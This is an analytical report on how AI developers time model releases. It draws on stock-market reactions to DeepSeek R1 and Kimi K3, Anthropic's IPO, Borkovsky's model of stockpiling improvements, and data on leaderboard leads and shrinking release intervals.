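A company that already reaches most of its market has less to gain from publicity. OpenAI announced around the end of July 2026 that it had reached one billion active users, five weeks before GPT-6 Astra and almost a year after its last whole-number release. At about the same time, it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, by 80%, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The price cut came too late to explain the milestone. So OpenAI reached a billion users during a year of point releases, although the fame of earlier generations may have helped.

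The argument for a dramatic launch is stronger for a little-known company than for OpenAI, whose improvements reach a billion people with or without press coverage. DeepSeek's chatbot rose to the top of the app stores after the release of R1 (Fortune, 2025), and most of the people who downloaded it had presumably not heard of the company a month earlier. That publicity would have been very expensive to buy.

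A new user's value depends on whether they stay. *OpenAI再发文*, by 赵, reports figures that OpenAI's Sarah Friar published soon after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Six months after signing up, individual subscribers sent about 50% more messages a day than in their first month and had tried about twice as many kinds of task. If the figures are right, users who join because of a launch become more attached to the product over time. But some of the increase may come from light users canceling, which raises the average among those who remain. The figures also cover subscribers in general, and people who join in the excitement of a launch may leave sooner.

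### Share prices after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Evidence on investment is harder to find, because most AI developers have been private companies with no daily share price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) instead examines how other companies' shares moved after two prominent Chinese releases. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, picked a short window around each reaction and calculated the change in closing price from its first day to its last.

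DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, but prices moved mainly between Friday, January 24, and Monday, January 27, after analyses and figures on the model's popularity had circulated. The window for R1 therefore covers a single trading day. The market reacted at once when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, so that window runs from the day before the release to the day after.

| Index or company | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
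|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Not available | −35.1% |
| OpenAI futures | Not available | −5.0% |
| Anthropic futures | Not available | −1.8% |

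The two broad American indexes fell by almost the same amount each time, but the largest losses were at different companies. In January 2025 they were at companies that make or use advanced chips, especially Nvidia. In July 2026 they were at MiniMax and Zhipu AI, Chinese developers that compete directly with Moonshot. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where people bet on what the companies' shares would be worth after a listing. These futures may have few traders, so their prices are less reliable than those of ordinary shares.

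Taboga's explanation starts from what each release revealed. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (the pieces of words a model writes) for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported training the underlying model for only about $5.6 million. Investors concluded that AI might need fewer chips than expected. Moonshot made no such claim. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used so many tokens that running a full set of tests on it cost only 29% less. It was another strong model at a fairly normal price, which was bad news mainly for companies selling similar models. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but earn their money from many other businesses, lost little.

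The table does not show how much of each change the release caused. Companies were reporting quarterly results during both windows, and the July window also coincided with a wider fall in chip stocks and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Taboga did not try to separate these influences and warned that the figures are not even upper limits on the effect of the releases, because other news could have pushed prices up as well as down. A fuller study would estimate how each share normally moves with the market and measure how far it departed from that pattern. A cruder comparison shows that Nvidia fell 14 percentage points more than the Nasdaq 100 in the first window and only 1.5 points more in the second, while Zhipu AI fell 32 points more. War and a general fall in chip stocks do not easily explain why Zhipu AI in particular did so badly.

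Two events are enough to show that investors sometimes sell heavily around the release of a model, and that who loses can vary a great deal. They are not evidence that investors reward large capability steps, because neither model advanced the frontier. R1 was about level with o1, which was already on sale, and Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index. Investors were surprised by the price of one model and the origin of both. Neither case compares a large release with several small ones, so they don't test the effect of waiting.

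The timing of the reaction to R1 offers some support for the idea that attention matters to investors. DeepSeek published the training cost on December 27, 2024, in its report on the underlying model. Chip stocks fell a month later, when R1 was at the top of the app stores. The cost may have meant little until R1 showed how good a model it could lead to. But the sell-off also came a week after R1's release, so investors seem to have acted when the model was getting wide attention rather than when the facts became available.

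The price changes also reflect what other companies lost rather than what the developer gained, since DeepSeek and Moonshot had no listed shares. Taboga cites a report that in the days after the release Moonshot was seeking a stock-market listing in Hong Kong at a value of about $30 billion, with annual recurring revenue of $300 million. At 100 times revenue, investors were probably paying mostly for future growth. Kimi K3 must have strengthened Moonshot's case, but we cannot tell how much value it added without a valuation from just before the launch.

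### Raising money without a launch

Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars on a plan to release nothing for years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company's founding statement promised a "straight shot" to a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with no other products along the way. This is an extreme form of stockpiling, which means holding back finished improvements to release them together or at a chosen moment.

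Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a reported valuation of $5 billion, and about $2 billion more in April 2025 at a reported valuation of $32 billion. Its valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months, although the company had no product, customers or published test results.

The investors paid without any launch, so the case hardly shows that a dramatic one is necessary, though it might seem to support waiting because a model nobody has seen cannot disappoint anyone. They were probably betting on Sutskever's research record, which few other founders could match. The amounts are also small for the industry. Anthropic, which sells its models and updates them often, raised 27 times as much in a single share offering in November 2026.

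Sutskever has since become more favorable to gradual release. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still saw an advantage in staying out of the market, because daily competition forces a company into difficult trade-offs. But he said the plan might change if superintelligence took longer than expected. He had also come to think it more important for people to see powerful AI before it fully arrives, because they find it hard to imagine from a description. He said that even a straight shot would end with a gradual release. None of these reasons concerned pleasing investors, but they mean that his company, the best-known example of planning a single great launch, is no longer firmly committed to one.

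### What a stock-market listing rewards

Anthropic's listing is a much larger test of what investors will pay for. The company sold shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and fell to just over $97 by the close, still 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

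Anthropic sold a record amount of stock in its listing without a new generation to show. Its releases in the months before included Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, both point releases. OpenAI, meanwhile, had just had the most popular launch in its history. Eleven weeks before the stock sale, The Algorithmic Bridge suggested, in a partly joking list of first reactions, that GPT-6 Astra had seriously damaged the story Anthropic was telling its future shareholders.

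The rival's launch in September could still have lowered Anthropic's valuation. Investors had earlier expected the company to be worth about $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026). But by November they had other reasons to pay less. American share indexes were at their lowest in seven months, Nvidia was in a scandal, and many people feared that AI spending had become a bubble. Nobody can separate the effect of the launch from the effects of these other events.

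According to Tangermann, Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 but the company lost $42 billion, so its investors were clearly not paying for present profits. Shareholders can check revenue growth more easily than progress toward superintelligence. But Anthropic's customers pay for models that keep improving, so an investor who looks only at sales is indirectly rewarding releases. The listing does suggest that those releases can come in small steps without putting investors off.

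A company may still want to time one large launch for its listing, but it would struggle to know whether the launch was worth the wait. Each additional 1% on the offer price would have brought Anthropic about $813 million. If releasing a new generation in the weeks before the sale could have raised the price by 1%, it would have paid for a considerable delay. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors, who may follow product news more closely than financial accounts. But bankers cannot price a company to within 1%. At the first day's closing price, the shares that Anthropic sold were worth nearly $14 billion more than it had received for them. Even a real effect of $813 million would be hard to detect alongside a pricing error of that size.

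OpenAI is also preparing to go public. In August 2026, headlines on Wallstreetcn, the Chinese financial site that published 赵's article, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $40 billion and that it might list in 2027 or earlier. The second headline also said that OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, had reassured staff after poor results by telling them that annualized revenue had already grown by 35% in the third quarter, two weeks before the launch of GPT-6 Astra. In the essay published after the launch, Friar wrote that OpenAI would judge its investments by how much demand they could serve, how quickly the money became productive and whether the returns justified the sums committed. Friar's account of how the business grows starts with better models, which it treats as a source of new work for customers to pay for.

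Large launches carry an added risk for a listed company, because it has to report its results every quarter. In the invented example in which each month's progress adds $10 million to monthly revenue, a one-month delay costs a developer $20 million if it releases every two months and $120 million if it releases once a year. If every release is equally likely to be late, the average loss over many years is the same, because the developer that releases every two months has six times as many releases to delay. But the yearly developer takes its whole loss in one quarter, where analysts will notice it. OpenAI came close to this in August, when the release of Astra depended on new safeguards and its leaders would not estimate how long the safeguards would take. *GPT 6* quotes a warning from a report at the time that even a short disruption could affect revenue expectations.

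## Overtaking rivals and how long a lead lasts

A developer that delays a release loses more than revenue if a rival releases something better in the meantime. But saving up improvements for one large release can also help the developer leapfrog the current leader, which means overtaking it in a single step, when a small release might only narrow the gap. The leader may have unreleased improvements too, so the value of waiting depends on what both companies have in reserve.

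### Two companies that can stockpile

In Borkovsky's model (2017), two competing companies repeatedly decide how much to spend on research and when to release the results. Borkovsky had in mind products such as diapers, whose makers periodically release new versions with better materials. AI developers face the same two decisions.

Three numbers describe the market at any moment: how much better company 1's product is than company 2's, how many unreleased improvements company 1 has, and how many company 2 has. In the state (0, 4, 4), the products are equally good and each company has four unreleased improvements.

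Each period represents four months and has five steps:

1. Both companies see all three numbers, and each learns privately what a release would cost it this time.
2. They set prices, and each customer buys one of the two products.
3. They decide at the same moment whether to release.
4. A company that releases finds out how many of its improvements work. Its stock falls to zero, because it loses the ones that fail.
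5. Both companies choose how much to spend on research. Spending more raises the chance of adding one improvement to the stock.

Suppose that in the state (0, 4, 4) only company 1 releases, and three of its four improvements work. The new state is (3, 0, 4). Company 1 now leads by three but has no improvements left to release, while company 2 still has four. If company 2 releases them next and all four work, it overtakes company 1 and leads by one.

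In this model, a company that saves up improvements for one large release reduces its release costs but wastes some of its research. The first improvement in a release has a 95% chance of working, the fourth 81% and the tenth 60%, because customers notice only so many new features and the features can interfere with each other. Ten improvements therefore add an average of 7.6 units of quality when released together, compared with 9.5 when released separately.

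### Races, truces and wars

How the companies behave depends on how much customers' tastes differ. If tastes are nearly identical, almost everyone buys the better product, and even a small lead is very profitable. The companies therefore race, and while they are close, both spend heavily on research and release often. The race ends when one falls so far behind that it gives up, which can happen before either has released anything. For example, if the products are equally good but company 1 has six unreleased improvements and company 2 has two, company 2 stops investing.

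Besides bringing in sales, a successful release discourages the rival from investing. Suppose two companies' products are level, each company has found one improvement, and company 1 releases its improvement successfully. Company 2's improvement might still fail, so company 2 has less reason to invest. When Borkovsky removed the risk of failure, the companies rushed their releases much less.

When tastes vary moderately, the race is milder and the companies sometimes reach a truce. Suppose the products are equally good, but company 1 has at least three unreleased improvements and company 2 has one. Company 2 almost stops investing, and company 1 also slows down while it waits for a period when releasing is cheap. If company 2 found a second improvement, company 1 would sharply increase its research and become much more likely to release its improvements, so company 2 would fall behind sooner.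 This threat deters company 2 only because company 1 has improvements ready to release.

When customers' tastes vary widely, even the worse product keeps many customers. The follower earns a lot by catching up, while the leader gains little by pulling further ahead. Borkovsky found three solutions for this case, and two of them include wars, in which both companies spend heavily after one builds up a large advantage in unreleased improvements. The follower spends more because it wants to catch up before the leader releases, and the leader rarely stays far ahead for long.

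The table gives the average lead in each case, on a scale where the largest possible lead is 20. Thirty periods are ten years.

| Customers' tastes | Behavior | Lead after 30 periods | Lead after 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | Race until one company gives up | 15.9 | 20.0 |
| Moderately varied | Mild race with truces | 9.8 | 20.0 |
| Widely varied | Truces | 6.8 | 19.8 |
| Widely varied | War if one company gets far ahead | 1.4 | 1.3 |
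| Widely varied | Heavy research while close, and war if one gets far ahead | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Borkovsky also solved a version in which every improvement reaches customers immediately. Races still occurred, but truces and wars did not. Unreleased improvements therefore affect how a rival behaves even while they earn nothing.

A higher release cost always means fewer releases for a developer without rivals, but competition can reverse this effect. The higher cost makes catching up more expensive, so a company that falls behind is more likely to stay behind. This makes first place more valuable, and while two companies are close, each sometimes releases more often despite the expense. In the case with moderately varied tastes, as the average release cost rises from its starting value of 40 units to 66.5, the leader's average lead after ten years tends to grow. Above 66.5, the lead shrinks again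 because the expense outweighs the benefit of leading. When tastes are nearly identical, the effect is slight because the companies are already competing hard.

### Which case resembles AI

AI developers release new versions as often as companies in a race, such as the one between Microsoft and Netscape over web browsers. The two companies released twelve versions between them from 1995 to 2001, until Microsoft had about 90% of the market. Microsoft then released no new version for five years, until Firefox began to take its users. No AI developer has won in this way, and several have stayed close to the front for years.

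Some customers can switch models more easily than others. A programmer who buys through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, can switch with little effort. A business that has connected a model to its own software, or a person with years of saved conversations, would lose more by switching. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter in which closed models handled about 80% of the traffic in mid-2025, although they cost around six times as much as open models and were only slightly better. Many customers evidently did not see open and closed models as interchangeable. But by July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American developers had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, and one start-up, Lindy, reportedly moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. The two percentages are not directly comparable, but they suggest that many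 buyers will switch if the price difference is large enough.

Market growth gives followers another reason to continue. In Borkovsky's model, the number of customers is fixed, so one company can gain only at the other's expense. On OpenRouter, however, weekly usage rose about 109-fold between January 2025 and July 2026. The four American developers' share fell from 64% to 23%, yet usage of their models still grew nearly 40-fold. A company in second or fifth place can grow quickly in such a market without overtaking anyone, and it can use that growth to raise money to keep competing.

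The last row of the table therefore seems closest to AI, where developers invest heavily even when they are level, and those that fall behind try to catch up. The comparison is loose because AI has more than two developers and, unlike Borkovsky's companies, they can learn from each other's products.

The model also assumes that each company can see the other's unreleased improvements. AI developers see only some of a rival's unreleased work, through research papers, announcements, staff who change jobs and early access for partners. Sometimes a developer reveals such work deliberately. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and released it on April 16, 2025. In a truce, such an announcement could persuade a rival to slow down. There is little sign that this one did, since DeepSeek released R1 a month after the announcement and other developers continued to release models.

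A stock of improvements can't deter rivals who can't see it, so a hidden stock should make truces rarer. It should also make companies slower to give up, because a company that would stop investing if it knew it was four improvements behind may continue if it believes it is level. Both effects suggest that contests in AI will last longer, and releases will be more frequent, than the model predicts for products that are equally close substitutes.

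### How long models stay in first place

GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months, according to Mantell and Stewart. First place changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the summer of 2026. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article in The Decoder based on the same data, reported a median lead of about seven weeks. OpenAI updated its main model about that often after GPT-5, so a typical lead now lasts about as long as one of OpenAI's release intervals.

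These are the record-holders from August 2025 to June 2026, with the scores Epoch AI published alongside its count. The scores include the "Pro" versions and come from a different fit than those in the earlier table of OpenAI's releases, so some differ by a few tenths of a point.

| Record-holder | Release date | ECI | Weeks in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | 8.7 |
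| GPT-5 Pro | October 7, 2025 | 150.5 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 153.4 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 154.7 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 155.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | 157.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | 161.3 | Still first in mid-June |

Frequent small releases can keep a company in first place for longer than any one of its models would stay there. OpenAI led for about six months from December 2025 by breaking its own record three times, although no model in the table whose time in first place has ended lasted nine weeks. On February 5, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.6 and would have taken the lead from GPT-5.2 Pro, but OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex the same day and stayed ahead by 0.3 points.

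Some of the 17 changes of leader were probably ties, though, because a difference of 0.3 points means very little. The error ranges of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex overlap almost completely, as do those of most neighboring models in the table. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, but in the scores above, Fable 5 has 161.0 and is 0.3 points behind. Epoch AI has since adopted a method that estimates how likely one model is to be better than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in November 2026 this method gave GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Astra and Opus 5.5 had both scored 169 the month before.

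Which model leads also depends on the test. Lee found that when GPT-6 Astra took first place on the ECI, it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. Linford (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops an AI index reshaped by hidden tests*, reported that Google's model ranked first at the end of October, just after Artificial Analysis had revised its index and made 60% of the tests private. Less than three weeks later, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, although it did badly in software engineering. With so many rankings, several developers can claim first place at once, which makes the claim less valuable to each.

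Leads over a particular group of rivals last much longer. Epoch AI found that every model that has led the ECI since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. An American developer can lose first place within weeks and still be months ahead of its Chinese competitors.

### How quickly rivals catch up

The most detailed evidence on catching up comes from *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026). The paper uses ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The data cover 422 models from 59 organizations between March 2024 and September 2026, and the paper focuses on eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

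For each new release, they compared the developer's improvement in a category with its gap to the best rival just before the release:

improvement = β × gap + usual level for that developer and category + general trend in that category and quarter + noise

They estimated β at 0.48, which means that if a developer was 10 points further behind than usual in some category, its next release improved by 4.8 points more than it otherwise would have. If the leader stood still and the same rate applied each time, an extra gap of 100 points would shrink to 52 after one release and 27 after two.

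The estimate was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study. Some of the apparent catching up is due to chance, because a model that scores badly by chance tends to be followed by one that scores better. Raman and colleagues checked for this and concluded that chance alone did not explain the result. The effect was strongest for weaker models, which had the most room to improve. This does not prove that competition caused the improvement, as developers may find it easier to fix their worst weaknesses.

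The top of the leaderboard also became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gaps to the 20th and 50th shrank by 61% and 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. On the usual scale for such ratings, people prefer the leader's answer to that of a model 100 points behind about 64% of the time.

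Leads get shorter as the number of rivals grows, even if no developer releases models more often. Suppose each rival releases a model every seven weeks, at times unrelated to the others, and every model is good enough to take first place. With one rival, a new leader keeps first place for 3.5 weeks on average. With four, the average falls to 1.4 weeks, because the leader loses its place to whichever rival releases next.

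First place also seems to matter less for sales when many models are nearly as good. On OpenRouter, models within 150 points of the LM Arena leader received 70% of the traffic that Raman and colleagues could match to the ratings. They also found that traffic became less concentrated between January 2025 and August 2026. The effective number of developers, meaning the number with equal shares that would produce the same concentration, grew to 2.7 times its initial level. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, and its customers probably switch more readily than most.

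The models did not become interchangeable, however. Raman and colleagues compared each developer's strengths across categories after allowing for its overall level. In 29 of 104 developer-category combinations, the same relative strength or weakness lasted through every quarter. Cohere, for example, was consistently better at creative writing than expected from its overall rating. These differences give a follower some customers that the leader can't easily take, as in Borkovsky's cases with varied tastes. But the differences shrank later in the period, which should make a race more likely.

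### Whether developers hold models in reserve

In Borkovsky's model, a company can keep finished improvements until it needs them against a rival. AI developers have a motive to do the same, at least briefly. Suppose a rival releases a model every seven weeks and each one takes first place. A developer that launches the day before the rival leads for a day, while one that launches the day after can lead for nearly seven weeks. In the invented example earlier in this report, holding back two months of progress costs $20 million a month, or a little under $5 million a week, so a developer can afford to wait a few days, but keeping a permanent reserve would be expensive.

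OpenAI's response to Gemini 3 could be a case of this. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, and took first place on the ECI with 153.4 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released five days earlier, scored 149.8. Twenty-three days after Google's launch, on December 11, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scored 153.8.

GPT-5.2 scored 3.9 points higher than a model only four weeks older, while the frontier trend implies a gain of about 1.1 points in that time. If the scores are accurate, OpenAI had probably made much of this progress before Google's launch. This doesn't show that OpenAI was holding back a finished model, since the work could have been well under way but incomplete. OpenAI may have brought the launch forward, or it may have already planned to launch on that date. Its updates between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 came 52 days apart on average, so even if it had ignored its rivals, there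 was roughly a 44% chance that it would release an update within the 23 days after Google's launch.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, also unsettled investors. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which moved to the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Some commentators took this as a sign that American developers keep trained models ready to release when a rival launches a strong one. Taboga notes that the sequence fits this idea but that no public evidence confirms it. One reason to doubt it is that Kimi K3 had entered the index in third place, behind Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5, so Anthropic did not need a new model to stay ahead.

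A launch soon after a rival's is weak evidence that the developer timed it in response, because so many companies release models. Between April 7 and April 24, 2026, Z.ai, Meta, Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek all did so. At that rate, almost every launch comes within days of a rival's, whether or not anyone planned it. A better test would compare the actual gaps between rivals' launches with the gaps that appear when each developer's dates are shifted at random. If the actual launches follow rivals' more closely than the shifted ones do, some developers are probably timing them. The test would not show how long a model had been ready before its launch, but records of when training and testing finished could.

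Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* notes that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the true gap between open and closed models may be larger than the public one. Some unreleased models are still in testing, and others are used only by the company's own researchers. Neither case shows whether a developer has kept back a finished model specifically to answer a rival, which remains an open question.

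### What a larger leap buys

Suppose two developers have equally capable internal models and improve at the same rate, 14 ECI points a year. One releases every seven weeks and the other once a year. Each yearly release is 14 points better than the last, but it puts the yearly developer ahead by at most 1.9 points, because the rival has already released all but the latest few weeks of the same progress. The rival retakes the lead with its next release, within seven weeks. The yearly developer then stays behind for at least 45 weeks, by as much as 14 points.

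Saving improvements for one large release increases the gain over the developer's own last model, but it does not extend the developer's lead over a rival. To stay ahead for longer, a developer needs a head start, meaning progress that its rival has not yet made. If the yearly developer's internal progress were 5 points ahead of its rival's, the rival would need about 19 weeks to catch up, plus the wait until its next release. But a developer with that head start could have the same lead through small releases, without spending most of the year behind. The main exception is a head start that depends on a secret, which a release might reveal.

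Leads since August 2025 fit this reasoning. Among the six completed runs in the table of record-holders, models that beat the previous record by a larger margin did not tend to stay in first place longer. Gemini 3 Pro had the largest margin, about 3 points, and the shortest stay. Six runs are too few to detect a weak relationship, but a strong one should have been visible.

Claude Fable 5.2 had an even larger margin. On November 9, 2026, it scored 174 on the ECI, 5 points above the previous record. If OpenAI had really been 5 points behind, catching up at the usual pace would have taken about 19 weeks. But by November 17, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Fable 5.2's score. OpenAI must have made most of that progress by November 9, so the public gap greatly overstated Anthropic's head start.

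GPT-4 and o1 are the best evidence that a large leap can still bring a long lead. Rivals needed about a year to match GPT-4, and o1 introduced a way of training models to reason that others then had to learn. Each model led because it could do something that rivals' models could not yet do. A developer that makes another such advance could again lead for months, whether it releases the advance in one step or several. Without such an advance, a developer that saves up improvements for a large release now leads for a few weeks at most, and spends much longer behind.

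## Why developers release small improvements often

A developer that holds back its improvements for a year spends much of that year behind its rivals, and the largest developers no longer wait that long. The table below lists the main releases by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from GPT-4 in March 2023 to mid-November 2026. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it includes each new version of a top model that the public could use, including point releases. It leaves out smaller and cheaper versions, "Pro" versions and models open only to partners. Anthropic's Fable and Opus models both count because each has at times been the company's best.

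| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (Mar. 14), GPT-4 Turbo (Nov. 6) | Claude (Mar. 14), Claude 2 (July 11), Claude 2.1 (Nov. 21) | PaLM 2 (May 10), Gemini 1.0 (Dec. 6) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (May 13), o1-preview (Sept. 12), o1 (Dec. 5) | Claude 3 Opus (Mar. 4), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 20), updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct. 22) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Feb. 15), Gemini 2.0 Flash (Dec. 11) |
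| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (Feb. 27), o3 (Apr. 16), GPT-5 (Aug. 7), GPT-5.1 (Nov. 12), GPT-5.2 (Dec. 11) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb. 24), Opus 4 (May 22), Opus 4.1 (Aug. 5), Sonnet 4.5 (Sept. 29), Opus 4.5 (Nov. 24) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar. 25), Gemini 3 Pro (Nov. 18) |
| 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (Feb. 5), GPT-5.4 (Mar. 5), GPT-5.5 (Apr. 23), GPT-5.6 Sol (by July), GPT-6 Astra (Sept. 3), GPT-6.2 Astra (by Nov. 17) | Opus 4.6 (Feb. 5), Opus 4.7 (April), Opus 4.8 (May 28), Fable 5 (June 9), Opus 5 (July 24), Fable 5.1 (Sept. 1), Opus 5.5 (Sept. 22), Fable 5.2 (Nov. 9) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (by March), Gemini 4 Argon (Oct. 13) |

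These are the median release intervals, with each interval assigned to the year in which it ended:

| Developer | 2023–2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 weeks | 12 weeks | About 8 weeks |
| Anthropic | 17 weeks | 11 weeks | About 6 weeks |

The approximate dates in 2026 could change a median by at most a week. Google has no median because the table lists only some of its versions and the intervals between them depend on which release date one uses. Google often offers a model as a preview, or only to partners, before the general release.

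Other counts give different intervals but the same trend. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 releases by seven developers up to July 2026. Anthropic's average interval between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same years. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news report, puts Anthropic's average at 46 days in the first half of 2026 and 26 in the second half. The two counts evidently include different models.

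Across all seven developers, the average time between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in 2026. Segreto attributes much of this fall to new companies entering the market, and finds that Google's interval lengthened in 2026. The count also misses at least one release. It lists nothing from Meta after April 2025, but Meta released Muse Spark in the spring of 2026, according to O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026).

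If the trend continued, a new frontier model would come out every day by about 2029. Segreto doubts that it will continue so smoothly, because developers can switch from yearly launches to small updates only once.

### Cheap updates on an expensive base

Small updates are cheap once a developer has a good pretrained model. In the earlier example, a new pretraining run costs $700 million and each release another $20 million. Once the developer has paid for the run, it can't recover that money by holding back an update, so an update is worth releasing if it brings in more than $20 million before another version replaces it. Seven versions from the same run cost an average of $120 million each, compared with $720 million for a version that needs its own run.

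Developers released both a large new generation and smaller updates in the first week of September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta and Google released Muse Spark 1.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC story, cites Noah Faro, head of technology at the start-up Farsight, who said that most of the week's releases, unlike GPT-6 Astra, were upgrades to existing models. Faro is an outsider, but his judgment fits the version numbers and OpenAI's account of Astra's large training run.

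A large training run can leave a gap in a developer's release schedule, as Google's did in 2026. According to 新智元, the company began its most ambitious pretraining run yet, for Gemini 4, in July. In the meantime it released small Flash models, and TechRadar's *I also want to feel the frontier* reported in September that some users had begun to doubt a new Pro model would ever appear. Many outsiders expected Gemini 4 around the end of the year, but Google's partners had it by September 30.

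AI may also be making updates easier to produce, though this is probably not the main reason releases have become more frequent. Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, and 新智元 attributes the faster releases to this increase. But from September 2024 to September 2026, the frontier gained about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) while release intervals fell by more than half, so developers were mostly dividing similar progress into smaller releases.

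### More customers, more to lose by waiting

An improvement earns nothing until it is released, and a developer with more sales loses more revenue by delaying it. In the earlier formula for the best interval between releases, T = √(2F/v), F is the release cost and v is the monthly revenue that a month's progress adds. If a developer's sales quadruple and nothing else changes, v also quadruples and the best interval halves.

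Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025. By this formula, that alone would have cut the best interval between its releases by a factor of about 3.5. The median interval fell only from 11 weeks to 6, perhaps because release costs also rose or because the company could not prepare new versions any faster. Sales growth is therefore enough to explain the shorter intervals, even if research did not speed up.

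If a new version costs less to run, releasing it sooner also saves money, because each week of delay is another week of running the more expensive one. On September 22, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 at a price 40% below its predecessor's, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna at half the earlier price, according to 新智元.

### How quickly customers move

A business that pays by use can send its requests to another company's model as soon as it finds a better one. By March 2026, the best models were close substitutes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives LM Arena ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic's best model, 1,495 for xAI's, 1,494 for Google's and 1,481 for OpenAI's. On the usual scale for such ratings, the 22-point gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models means people prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 53% of the time. When models are this close, even a small improvement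 in capability could win or keep a customer.

The most detailed figures on switching models come from Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps. Its AI Gateway passes requests from customers' software to hundreds of models, so a customer can change models by editing a setting. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November that models on the gateway had a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic went to models less than two months old. If half-life means that a model's traffic halves every six weeks, a quarter of that traffic remains after 12 weeks and about 5% after half a year.

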